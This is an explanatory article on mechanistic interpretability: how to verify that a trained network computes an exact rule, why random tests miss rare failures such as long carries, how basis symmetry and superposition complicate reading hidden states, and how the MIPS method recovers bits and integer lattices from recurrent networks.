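# Verifying that a neural network has learned an exact rule: finding the right basis and testing extracted algorithms against numerical error

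## What does it mean for a network to have learned an exact rule?

Mechanistic interpretability studies how trained neural networks arrive at their answers. Some researchers in the field train a network on a task such as addition, extract a procedure from its internal numbers, and report that the network has learned the rule. A rule here is a function that can be stated exactly, together with the inputs it covers. That claim can mean several things, and evidence that settles one of them may have no bearing on another.

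### Networks, hidden states and finite state machines

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by constants called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero). A layer's outputs are called its activations. They change with the input, while the weights are fixed once training ends. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over thousands of steps until the outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples. Nobody writes down a procedure for producing those answers. As Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, developers design the training process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms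 it produces.

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. Between items it holds a list of numbers, the hidden state, which is all it keeps of what came before. With xᵢ for the i-th input, hᵢ for the hidden state after that input and yᵢ for the output, the network comes down to two functions:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Training fixes f and g, and the network applies the same two functions at every step, however long the sequence. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead processes the whole sequence at once through a stack of layers. In these layers, a mechanism called attention lets each position use the activations at other positions. The transformer's hidden state at a position is the list of numbers it holds there between two consecutive layers.

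A finite state machine also reads a sequence step by step, but everything in it is exact. It has a finite list of states, a starting state, a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and input symbol, and an output for each state. *A Finite State Machine Approach to Algorithmic Lateral Inhibition* recounts Marvin Minsky's early result that a recurrent network of simple on-off units can simulate any such machine. So a recurrent network can behave exactly, but training may not produce one that does, because the hidden state of a trained network consists of real numbers. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, note that such a network may amount to a machine with infinitely many states.

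### A network that adds two binary numbers

In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a recurrent network to add two ten-digit binary numbers. At each step, the network receives one digit from each number, starting from the right, and outputs one digit of the sum. This is how people add on paper, carrying from one column to the next.

A network can add two binary numbers by storing two bits, the current sum bit and the carry. At each step, it receives one digit from each number, p and q, and combines them with the carry from the previous step, c. The new sum bit is 1 when an odd number of p, q and c are 1, and the new carry is 1 when at least two of them are. For 3 (011) plus 1 (001), the first step adds the rightmost digits, 1 and 1, which gives a sum bit of 0 and a carry of 1. The second step adds 1, 0 and the carry, which again gives a sum bit of 0 and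 a carry of 1. The third adds 0, 0 and the carry, which gives a sum bit of 1, so the result is 100, or 4. The network has to store the carry because the next step needs it, and the sum bit because the output function g takes only the hidden state as input. Two bits make four possible states, so a finite state machine with four states can add numbers of any length.

The hidden state of the trained network held two real numbers. When Michaud and colleagues plotted about 10,000 hidden states, the points fell into four tight clusters, which they interpreted as the four combinations of sum bit and carry bit. Their extraction method, MIPS, then produced a short Python program that uses exactly the two formulas above. This algorithm is known as the ripple-carry adder. The program discards the last carry, so the rule is addition modulo 1,024, and 1,023 + 1 gives 0.

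### Four claims in one sentence

Take N for the network, R for the rule and D for the domain, the set of inputs for which someone makes the claim. "N has learned R" can then mean any of these:

1. N gives the same answers as R on inputs sampled from D.
2. N gives the same answer as R on every input in D.
3. N reaches its answers by R's own steps. (A function as such has no steps, so whoever says this must also name a procedure. For the adder, the procedure computes a carry, stores it and uses it at the next digit.)
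4. N would go on giving R's answers outside D, for instance on strings of a hundred digits after training on strings of ten.

Agreement on a sample is the easiest kind of agreement to show and to overrate. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM, a widely used type of recurrent network, to recognise simple email addresses. It made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Their search for counterexamples found one in 1.6 seconds: the network accepted "25.net" as an address, although it has no @ sign. Random sampling found no counterexamples in 400 seconds.

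In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) distinguish statistical learning from exact learning mathematically. Statistical learning tries to minimize the average error over inputs from some distribution, while exact learning, a notion they take from Dana Angluin's 1988 work, tries to minimize the error on the worst input. If each input has one correct answer and every answer is scored as right or wrong, the worst-case error is either 0 or 1, and a single wrong answer makes it 1. They also show that the worst-case error equals the highest average error over all possible distributions. A test score covers only one of those distributions, the one that supplied the test inputs.

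Random tests of addition tend to miss inputs with long carries. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016), in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, studied a network that repeats the same few layers as many times as the input has digits. Their trained adders got every digit right in more than 99% of random sums, on numbers much longer than those in training. But they typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 digits. On random binary inputs a carry travels k digits with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so a random test hardly ever contains a carry that long.

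Random testing is less likely to catch a network that fails on the longest carries as the numbers get longer. In the ten-digit binary adder, a carry runs from the first digit to the last when the first pair of digits is 1 and 1 (probability 1/4) and each of the other nine pairs has exactly one 1 (probability 1/2 each). The combined probability is 2⁻¹¹, which is 512 of the 2²⁰ possible pairs of numbers. A random test of 65,536 sums would include about 32 of these and would almost certainly expose a network that failed on them all. With thirty digits, the probability drops to 2⁻³¹, and only about one such test in 33,000 would include even one.

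### What a perfect test score leaves open

Michaud and colleagues evaluated their networks on batches of 65,536 samples. Suppose the adder gets every sum right in one such batch of inputs drawn uniformly at random. If the network is wrong on a fraction p of the domain, the chance that n random inputs reveal no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the p at which this chance falls to 5%. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, the bound is about 3/n.

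With n = 65,536 this gives 0.0000458, or roughly one error in 21,800 inputs. Two ten-digit strings can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different inputs, so at that rate a network could pass the test without an error and still get about 48 sums wrong. A network with exactly 48 wrong sums would pass about 5% of the time, and one with a single wrong sum would pass about 94% of the time. Medical researchers use the same bound for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* likewise warns that detecting no events does not mean the treatment cannot cause the event.

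The bound of 48 wrong sums is somewhat too low here, because it assumes that someone picks the network before testing it. Michaud and colleagues trained five networks of each size, from different random starting weights, and accepted a size if any of them scored 100%. If all five had 48 wrong sums, the chance that at least one passed a batch would be about 23%, compared with 5% for a single network. Testing the chosen network on a fresh batch would remove this problem.

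The bound also doesn't carry over to inputs from a different source. Weiss and colleagues cite a network for reading out numbers that Gorman and Sproat trained on 22 million samples and validated on another 2.2 million, with no errors on either set. By the 3/n formula, the expected number of errors in a blind test of 240,000 samples should have been at most a third, but the network made occasional errors. Either the blind samples differed from the earlier ones or the validation set had helped to select the network, and the formula doesn't cover either case.

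We can run the ten-digit adder on all 1,048,576 inputs, only sixteen times as many as in the test, so we don't need to estimate anything. A complete check amounts to a proof for that domain. Checking every input soon becomes impractical as the strings get longer. Two twenty-digit strings give about 1.1 trillion inputs, and two 32-digit strings give about 18 billion billion.

### Right answers by other steps

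If the complete check finds no error, the network provably computes the rule's function on ten-digit numbers. It may still do so without carrying, since in principle it could store all the answers in an enormous table.

Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. It used a strategy based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as combinations of waves, rather than the simple carries a person might use. Researchers understood this strategy only in retrospect.

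A simpler example is a program that Michaud and colleagues extracted for bitwise AND, where the output is 1 if both incoming digits are 1. Each output depends only on the current pair of digits, so the task needs no memory, but the program keeps two bits from step to step. One records whether the current digits are equal. The other depends, when the digits differ, on what both bits were one step earlier. Because the program outputs 1 only if both bits are 1, this history never affects the answer, and the program computes AND perfectly. The outputs alone would give no reason to suspect that the second bit exists.

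The gap can open in the other direction too. A network might compute and pass on carries just as the procedure prescribes and then lose one after twenty digits. Its steps would be right and its function wrong. (Whether an occasional slip is enough to show that it was never following the rule is a version of an old philosophical problem about rule-following.)

### Beyond the domain

Testing a network on every ten-digit input does not show that it will be correct on eleven-digit inputs. Kaiser and Sutskever (*Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, 2015) found that, on binary addition, an LSTM with attention generalised only to 25-digit numbers, and a recurrent network with an added stack for memory worked up to 100 digits.

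Harder training examples do not necessarily help. When Price and colleagues added long carries to training data of 20-digit numbers, the networks usually handled carries of length 20 but still failed at length 30. Networks that behaved alike on short carries could also differ widely on long ones because of the random seed alone. The team trained 1,121 decimal adders that differed only in their seed, and recorded the carry length at which each began to fail more than half the time. That length was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of them and at least 33 for another 5.5%, with the best reaching 112.

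An argument about how a network computes each step could establish that it will be right at every length, which no finite set of tests can do. If each hidden state of the adder landed exactly on one of four points, and the transitions between those points matched the carry table, the same table would apply at step 11 and step 11,000. Real hidden states only land near the four points, so the argument also has to show that the small deviations never build up into a wrong digit.

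### From hidden numbers to a program

Researchers extract a program from a network to find out what steps the network takes. First they choose a basis, a set of directions along which to read the hidden state, so that each coordinate becomes a variable of the program. Then they replace the numbers with exact values, such as 1 for 0.98. A mistake at either stage can lead them to make a false claim about the network with confidence.

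An adder could store the sum bit s and the carry bit c as the pair (s + c, s − c), so its four states would be (0, 0), (1, 1), (1, −1) and (2, 0). Someone who reads only the first number sees 0, 1 or 2 and, when it is 1, cannot tell which of the two bits is set. They might conclude that the network keeps a tally and has no carry, even though the carry is half the difference between the two numbers. A researcher with enough freedom in choosing directions can also make the opposite mistake, by finding a variable that looks like a carry but that the network never uses.

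Grouping a network's numerical states too coarsely can produce the wrong rule. Weiss and colleagues also tried a simpler method on their email network. It sorted the hidden states into as many as 100 clusters and treated each cluster as a single state. The resulting finite state machine rejected every string, including addresses that the network accepted.

An extracted program can also make the network look more accurate than it is. Michaud and colleagues call the network "fuzzy and continuous" and the program "precise and discrete". Suppose that on one pair of numbers in a million, small errors build up in the network until a carry that should be close to 1 comes out as 0.48 and is treated as 0. The program gets that sum right because it rounds the carry at every step, which stops the errors from building up. A proof that the program is correct would be sound, but the network would still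 give the wrong answer. Michaud and colleagues did prove that their extracted adder is correct, using a verification tool called Dafny. They describe the result as covering any binary numbers, although the code they verified accepts only strings of length ten. The proof is about the Python program's logic and does not connect it to the network's weights.

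## Why is there a choice of basis at all?

Chris Olah's 2022 essay on variables and interpretable bases, which set out the programme behind this kind of work, compared a trained network to a compiled computer program. The weights correspond to the machine code and the activations to the memory, so following the code requires finding out where each variable is stored. In ordinary memory each variable has its own address, but a network can spread one variable over all the numbers in a hidden state and still produce exactly the same outputs.

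### The symmetry

Take a recurrent network with a linear update:

hᵢ = Whᵢ₋₁ + Vxᵢ + b

yᵢ = G(Uhᵢ + c)

Here W, V and U are matrices of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and G is whatever the output network does after its first linear step. Now pick any invertible matrix A, meaning one whose effect another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo, and define a new state h′ = Ah. Multiplying the first equation by A and writing h as A⁻¹h′ gives:

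h′ᵢ = (AWA⁻¹)h′ᵢ₋₁ + (AV)xᵢ + Ab

yᵢ = G((UA⁻¹)h′ᵢ + c)

This is a network of the same form with different weights. If it starts from Ah₀, it gives the same output as the original at every step on every input, so comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them. When the hidden state has n numbers, we can choose n² entries of A, which is 4 entries for n = 2 and 16,384 for n = 128.

The update can contain nonlinear units, as long as a linear map writes the hidden state and linear maps read it. The writing map then absorbs A and the reading maps absorb A⁻¹.

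Michaud and colleagues attribute the unreadable weights of their trained networks to this symmetry. Training starts from random weights, so it ends at a more or less random member of a large family of equivalent networks.

### Storing two numbers

One of their tasks was to output the sum of the last two numbers in a sequence. A clean solution keeps the current number in a and the previous one in b:

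new a = x

new b = a

y = new a + new b

On the inputs 3, 5, 2, starting from zeros, the states are (3, 0), (5, 3) and (2, 5), and the outputs are 3, 8 and 7.

Now store u = a + 2b and v = a + b instead. Working through the substitution gives:

new u = −2u + 4v + x

new v = −u + 2v + x

y = new v

The states become (3, 3), (11, 8) and (12, 7), and the outputs are again 3, 8 and 7. The state still contains both numbers, the previous one as u − v and the current one as 2v − u, but few people would guess that from the code.

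Trained networks tend to look like the second version. For the sum of the last five numbers, Michaud and colleagues first extracted a program whose variables started at values such as 198 and 483, with lines such as "b − c − d − e + x + 480". After they changed the coordinates, using normal forms and lattices (described later), the program had five variables that pass each number from one to the next and an output that adds them up. They suggest that messy encodings are common because there are many more of them than tidy ones.

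### What a nonlinearity fixes

The freedom shrinks sharply where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, as ReLU does when it replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose we replace the list z that enters a ReLU layer by Az. The next layer can compensate only if the layer's new output is some matrix B times its old output. For each row a of A and the matching row b of B, this requires

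max(0, a·z) = b·ReLU(z) for every z.

Let z be −1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The right side is 0, so aⱼ can't be negative. With 1 in position j instead, the equation gives aⱼ = bⱼ. If z also has −t in another position k, for any positive t, the right side is still aⱼ and the left side is max(0, aⱼ − t·aₖ), so if aⱼ is positive, aₖ must be zero. Since A is invertible, each row therefore has exactly one positive entry and zeros elsewhere, and no two rows have their positive entry in the same position. So A can only reorder the units and scale each by a positive factor.

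Researchers call such a basis privileged because the architecture, or sometimes the training, singles out its directions. A privileged basis is a reason to look at individual units first, but it doesn't guarantee that each unit holds one variable. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things.

### The transformer's residual stream

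Each layer of a transformer adds its output to the hidden state at every position, and researchers call this running total the residual stream. Linear maps write to the stream and linear maps read from it. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why one would therefore expect its coordinates to mean nothing in particular. (Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer, and even the most neutral way of doing so leaves only rotations and reflections free.)

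Measurements did not support this. Tim Dettmers had found that in large transformers a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues counted 20 to 60 such coordinates in a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model whose residual stream has 1,280 coordinates.

They also devised a test that needs no cut-off for what counts as large. A feature that points in a random direction adds a little to every coordinate, so the coordinates should follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. The model's activations had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. A kurtosis of 3 would not have ruled out a privileged basis, because such a basis can also happen to give that value.

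To find the cause, the team replaced LayerNorm, the usual rescaling step, with one that treats all directions alike, but the outliers remained. Training models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers removed the outliers from the stream without hurting performance, so transformers evidently don't need them. The team provisionally attributed the outliers to the main remaining candidate, Adam, the standard training algorithm. Adam sets a separate step size for each weight from running averages of that weight's past gradients, so its updates depend on the coordinates used for the weights.

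Later experiments largely support the suspicion. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model with Adam and with SGD, a simpler method that is unaffected by rotating the coordinates. Kurtosis rose to more than 100 above the bell curve's value with Adam but stayed close to that value with SGD. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam and about 3 with SGD. They then modified Adam to keep its running averages in randomly rotated coordinates, which reduced kurtosis to 3.0 with nearly the same performance.

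However, those models had a modified rescaling step and a modified attention formula. When Kaul and colleagues kept the rotated optimiser, kurtosis rose again to 188 with LayerNorm restored, and to 323 with ordinary attention restored. Elhage and colleagues showed that outliers can appear without LayerNorm, but LayerNorm can also help produce them when Adam's basis preference is gone. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) adds another factor, since the worst outliers appeared in the layer where the representations of different inputs had become most alike.

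These coordinates may distract someone looking for variables. Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates stand out whatever the input, and suspect that they don't correspond to anything meaningful in it. *S2D* (2026) similarly argues that, although the dominant directions carry meaning, their extreme size is mostly a by-product of training.

Guda, in *content based privilege transformer residual streams*, proposes a different kind of privilege, tied to the token the model is about to predict. Each token has its own direction in the output weights, and the predicted token's direction lies 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which the residual stream varies most. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are typically about 89 degrees apart, so such a large angle is not very surprising. And because the predicted token changes between predictions, its direction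 can't provide fixed coordinates for a program.

### More features than dimensions

A basis for n numbers has exactly n directions, so it can supply at most n variables. Networks seem to get around this limit by superposition, using overlapping directions to store more features than there are dimensions.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions point 120 degrees apart. Each feature's reading is the projection of the state onto its direction, followed by ReLU. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the projections are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU turns them into the correct readings, 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both active with value 1, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so the readings are ½, ½ and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. The scheme works as long as the features rarely occur together. No change of basis can give each feature its own coordinate, because there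 are three features and only two coordinates.

In such cases no basis in the strict sense fits, so researchers look for a longer list of directions, only a few of which are active at a time, often with sparse autoencoders. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. The problem may extend beyond activations. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly, in *Further investigation of attention superposition*, studied a toy model that has to fit several attention patterns into fewer attention heads, and found a similar geometry.

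Superposition is especially awkward for exact rules. A reading of ½ may come from interference by a second feature, so rounding it to 0 or 1 may introduce a mistake.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Choosing directions also involves choosing what to look for. The best-known example uses Othello, a board game in which two players place black and white discs on 64 tiles and flip the opponent's discs by enclosing them. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games, written only as lists of moves. The next move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

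To find out whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that used the network's activations to predict whether a tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of tiles wrong at every layer, only a little better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra nonlinear layer got the error down to 1.7%. They concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly.

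Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same network and changed the question. They asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Their comparison gives the accuracy at the best layer:

| Probe | Categories | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
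| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A linear probe can fail to recover a disc's colour even when the network linearly represents both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. For an occupied tile, let m be 1 if the disc belongs to the player to move ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"), and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when mt = 1 and white when mt = −1. No linear formula pm + qt + r can be positive in both black cases and negative in both white ones, because adding the two inequalities for black gives 2r > 0 and adding the two for white gives 2r < 0.

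The 75% fits this explanation. In the games of Li and colleagues, about 53% of tiles are empty on average, so a probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest would score about 76.5%.

The nonlinear probe could in effect do the multiplication itself, so its success showed that the information was present but not that the network used colour as a variable. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to one player's moves, which suggests that the network computes the board state in terms of "mine" and "yours". Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and report that the models learned very similar board features.

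Knowing the right variables still doesn't reveal the algorithm. Nanda and colleagues found that in Othello-GPT, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board. Later work on the model found evidence of many independent decision rules, each covering a small part of the board, so the board variables could be the product of many heuristics. A single compact algorithm might exist alongside them.

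### When is a basis the right one?

Researchers usually defend a choice of basis on one of four grounds: each variable depends on few others, the resulting program is short, changing a variable inside the network changes the output as the program predicts, or the values lie close to exact ones, such as integers.

These criteria can all be satisfied by more than one basis. Go back to the network that adds the last two numbers, and store the current number a together with the sum s:

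new a = x

new s = a + x

y = new s

This program has four non-zero weights, the same as the clean version and three fewer than the mixed one. All its values are integers when the inputs are. It also passes every intervention test. For example, raising a by 1 while holding s fixed should leave the current output unchanged and raise the next one by 1, and it does. In the clean coordinates, the same change raises the current number by 1 and lowers the previous one by 1, and the clean program predicts the same outputs. The question of whether the network "really" stores the previous number or the sum has no answer here, because both programs describe the same states and the same computation.

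Exact values alone are an especially weak guide to the right basis, because the mixed variables u and v are also integers, as are the variables in the messy program for five numbers. Michaud and colleagues note that any integer matrix with determinant 1 or −1 turns one set of integer coordinates into another, and infinitely many such matrices exist in two or more dimensions.

Exactness can also conflict with simplicity. A network could count steps modulo 8 by moving a point around a circle, 45 degrees at a time. One rotation matrix describes the update, but no linear change of coordinates turns all eight points into pairs of integers, because the two neighbours of any point, as vectors from the centre, add up to √2 times that point, and √2 is irrational. Labelling the points 0 to 7 gives exact values, but the labels are not a linear function of the state, and the update needs a special case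 for going from 7 back to 0.

Interventions don't always single out a basis either. Using the "mine and yours" basis, Nanda and colleagues changed the colour of a disc inside Othello-GPT by adding a vector to the activations, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions had 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.723 without the edit. Editing through the nonlinear black-and-white probe gave 0.12. The main reason to favour "mine and yours" is that its edit is a single addition, while the black-and-white edit needs several rounds of optimisation.

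The linear edit still worked late in the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without it, even though by then the network often computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board. The board variables still influence the output at that stage, but a program that always computes the board before the moves would get the order wrong.

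## How are integers and bits recovered from a recurrent network's hidden state?

MIPS, the method Michaud and colleagues used to produce the adder program, automatically converts a trained recurrent network into Python code. It first searches for a small network that can do the task. It then changes the network's coordinates to simplify the weights, replaces the hidden states with bits or integers, and looks for formulas that reproduce the resulting tables.

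### Searching for a small network

Five whole numbers describe a network's size: the dimension of the hidden state (up to 128), and the width (up to 256) and depth (up to 3) of both the update function f and the output function g. That makes 75,497,472 possible sizes. Michaud and colleagues rank them by giving first priority to a shallow g, followed by a shallow f, a small hidden state and narrow layers. Starting near the bottom of the ranking, they train five networks at each size they try and move up until one gets a whole test batch right. They then use binary search below that size to look for a smaller network that also works. This assumes that when one size fails, all lower-ranked sizes fail too. That isn't certain with five attempts per size, so the result may not be the smallest possible network.

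The size of the hidden state alone can be a clue to the algorithm. A network needed k + 1 hidden numbers to output the number from k steps earlier, enough to hold the current number and the k before it.

However, the search also favours networks that are right only after rounding. For bitwise OR, it chose an entirely linear network, although no linear function of two bits equals OR. The reported test loss is 0.0303. An output that is off by e has a loss of ½ ln(1 + e²), which is 0.0303 when e = 0.25. A network that outputs ¼ + (p + q)/2 would have this loss, since its outputs for the four inputs are 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.25, each off by 0.25. They round to 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the network would count as 100% accurate without producing an exact bit.

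### Simplifying the weights

MIPS next applies five transformations, called normalisers, in a fixed order. The mixed network from the previous section, which adds the last two numbers, shows what they do:

new u = −2u + 4v + x

new v = −u + 2v + x

y = new v

Its update matrix W has the rows (−2, 4) and (−1, 2), and the input enters through V = (1, 1).

**Whitening** rescales the hidden states so that they spread out equally in every direction. Its only purpose is to make the next step, which undoes the rescaling, numerically stable. It doesn't make the network easier to read.

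**Jordan normal form** makes the updates of the hidden numbers as independent of each other as possible. They would be fully independent if W could be made diagonal, but this W cannot. A diagonal form would have the eigenvalues of W on its diagonal, which are the factors by which W scales vectors without turning them. Applying W twice gives zero, so both eigenvalues are 0 and the diagonal form would be all zeros. Only the zero matrix has that form, and W is not zero.

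The Jordan normal form, which exists for every square matrix, has the eigenvalues on the diagonal and may have ones just above it. (It can contain complex numbers. MIPS turns each complex pair into a real block that rotates and scales two coordinates.) Here its rows are (0, 1) and (0, 0), so it copies the second number into the first and clears the second. Networks that pass a number along for a few steps need such a matrix. The coordinates p and q, defined by u = 4p and v = 2p + q, give this form:

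new p = q + x/4

new q = x/2

**The Toeplitz step** uses the freedom that remains. Replacing p with sp + tq and q with sq leaves the Jordan form unchanged for any t and any non-zero s, so MIPS can choose s and t to simplify how the input enters. (The matrices that do this are upper triangular and constant along each diagonal, which makes them Toeplitz matrices.) With s = 2 and t = −1, the new variables are b = 2p − q and a = 2q:

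new a = x

new b = a

y = new a + new b

We are back at the clean program, where a is the current number and b the previous one.

**De-biasing** moves constants out of the update when they affect only the output. If the second line were "new b = a + 5", the 5 would change the current output but would not affect any later state, because the update doesn't use b. MIPS removes the 5 from the update and adds it to the output.

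**Quantisation** rounds every weight and constant within 0.01 of an integer to that integer. This can change the network's outputs on long inputs, whereas the other normalisers are meant to preserve them.

The Jordan and Toeplitz steps are designed for a linear update. For a nonlinear update, Michaud and colleagues calculate W as if the nonlinearities weren't there. The binary adder's update is nonlinear because it contains a layer of four ReLU units. Changing coordinates still preserves the adder's outputs, but the new coordinates aren't guaranteed to be simpler.

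### Why almost zero is a problem

Training would never produce a matrix whose square is exactly zero. Michaud and colleagues use the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (δ, 0) to illustrate the difficulty. It copies the second number into the first, as before, but also copies a fraction δ of the first into the second.

With δ = 0, this matrix is already in Jordan normal form. With δ = 0.0001, its eigenvalues are √δ and −√δ, or 0.01 and −0.01. Because they differ, the Jordan form is diagonal, with 0.01 and −0.01 as its entries, and the 1 above the diagonal disappears. The coordinates change even more. If p is the previous number and q the current one, the new variables are p/2 + 50q and p/2 − 50q. For p = 3 and q = 5, they are 251.5 and −248.5. The coefficient of q is 1/(2√δ) in magnitude, so these variables grow as the network gets closer to a perfect copy.

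Calculating with more decimal places wouldn't help, because δ really is 0.0001 and the diagonal form is correct for that matrix. Michaud and colleagues therefore describe the difficulty as mathematical and not only numerical. Someone has to decide how large δ can be and still count as zero.

The algorithm treats eigenvalues as equal when they are no more than 0.7 apart, which is a surprisingly generous threshold. This is safe if the true eigenvalues are 0, 1 and −1, as they are in many networks that store numbers or keep running totals. But it would merge 1 with 0.5, so the algorithm could extract the wrong program from a network that keeps a running total alongside a memory that halves at every step.

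### Clusters as bits

For discrete inputs, Michaud and colleagues treat the trained network as a finite state machine. Any recurrent network is one when its inputs have limited length, because it has at most one hidden state for each sequence it reads. The ten-digit adder could have up to 1,398,100 states from the first step onward. The machine is readable only because these states fall into four clusters.

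In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) offer an explanation for why hidden states merge during training. They trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on every bit string up to length 10 to output whether the number of ones was odd or even, and tracked which strings led to the same hidden state. At first the states formed a tree that branched at every bit. Around the time the training loss reached zero, the states began to merge until only a finite number remained. The loss then also went to zero in tests on strings of up to 10,000 bits.

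Van Rossem and Saxe use continuity to explain why hidden states merge. Suppose two strings lead to nearby hidden states and need the same outputs whatever follows, and the network already handles the first string correctly. Moving the second state towards the first also moves its output towards the right answer, so training can reduce the loss by merging the two. They found that all 103,460 merged pairs agreed on every possible future output. Their theory also predicts that states reached by short strings may stay separate even when the task doesn't require it, so an extracted machine can have more states than necessary.

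When the hidden states form 2ᵇ clusters, MIPS interprets them as b bits. The clustering doesn't determine which cluster stands for which combination of bits, so MIPS tries all (2ᵇ)! labellings and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 labellings for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. This may be why MIPS solved the parity of the last three bits but not of the last four, for which a network needs 16 states.

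The shortest-program rule also decides what the bits mean. In the adder, one bit is the carry because that labelling makes the code short.

A network can store bits without giving each one its own direction. In some cases Michaud and colleagues found the clusters at the corners of a parallelogram (or its higher-dimensional equivalent), so each bit had its own direction, but in others the arrangement looked random. The network for the parity of the last two bits has only one hidden number, so the four clusters that represent its program's two bits all lie on a line. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a linear encoding is less useful for bits because the operations on them are nonlinear.

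### Integers as a lattice

MIPS recovers integers by looking for a lattice, a regular grid of points that may be stretched or slanted, because integers can take too many values for it to try every labelling. If a hidden state h encodes the list of integers k, then h = Ak + b, where the columns of the matrix A are the steps between neighbouring grid points and b is an offset.

Suppose a network encodes integers in one hidden number, which takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Neighbouring values differ by 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5. The largest number that divides all three differences evenly is 1.5, so this is the spacing between consecutive integers. Subtracting an offset of 0.2 and dividing by 1.5 gives 1, 2, 4 and 5. An offset of 1.7 would work equally well and give 0, 1, 3 and 4.

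The lattice also depends on which states occur in the data. The value for 3 is missing here, which doesn't affect the result. But if only 1.7, 4.7 and 7.7 had occurred, the spacing would have come out as 3.

MIPS finds the spacing with Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor (GCD). The algorithm divides the larger number by the smaller one, then the smaller one by the remainder, and continues until the remainder is 0. For 55 and 45, the remainders are 10, 5 and 0, so the GCD is 5.

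A little noise is enough to break this method. If two separations are 1.50 and 3.01, dividing 3.01 by 1.50 gives 2 with a remainder of 0.01. Dividing 1.50 by 0.01 then gives exactly 150, so the algorithm returns a spacing of 0.01. Every point fits this lattice, but the spacing is 150 times too small, so states that should be labelled 1 and 2 get labels 150 apart.

Michaud and colleagues therefore treat any remainder below a threshold as zero. In this example, every threshold between 0.01 and 1.50 gives the right answer. A threshold that is too high makes the lattice too coarse. For instance, separations of 1.5 and 2.0 have a common spacing of 0.5, but a threshold of 0.6 would discard the remainder of 0.5 and return 1.5. Errors can also build up from one division to the next, so the team uses only states from a small region of the hidden space, which should keep the number of divisions low.

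### Choosing the threshold by description length

The best threshold and region size vary from network to network. MIPS tries thresholds from 0.001 to 1 and regions containing from 0.1% to 100% of the states, then keeps the lattice that describes the data most briefly. For a state with integer labels Z that lies a distance r from its lattice point, the description length is

log(1 + |Z|²) + log(1 + (r/0.0001)²)

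The first term penalises large labels and the second penalises poor fit. We can apply this to three points at 0, 1.50 and 4.51, which have the separations above. With natural logarithms and an offset of zero, the totals are:

| Spacing | Labels | Cost of labels | Cost of misfit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0, 150, 451 | 22.2 | 0 | 22.2 |
| 1.50 | 0, 1, 3 | 3.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 |

The coarser lattice wins, even though it misses one point by 0.01.

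MIPS applies another threshold to the reconstruction error, which ranges from 0 for a perfect lattice to 1 for no structure, and reports a lattice only if the error is below it. Michaud and colleagues report that any cut-off from 0.01 to 0.1 would have given the same results.

### More than one dimension

When the hidden state has two numbers, MIPS uses areas instead of lengths. Any two vectors between lattice points span a parallelogram whose area is a whole-number multiple of the smallest lattice cell's area.

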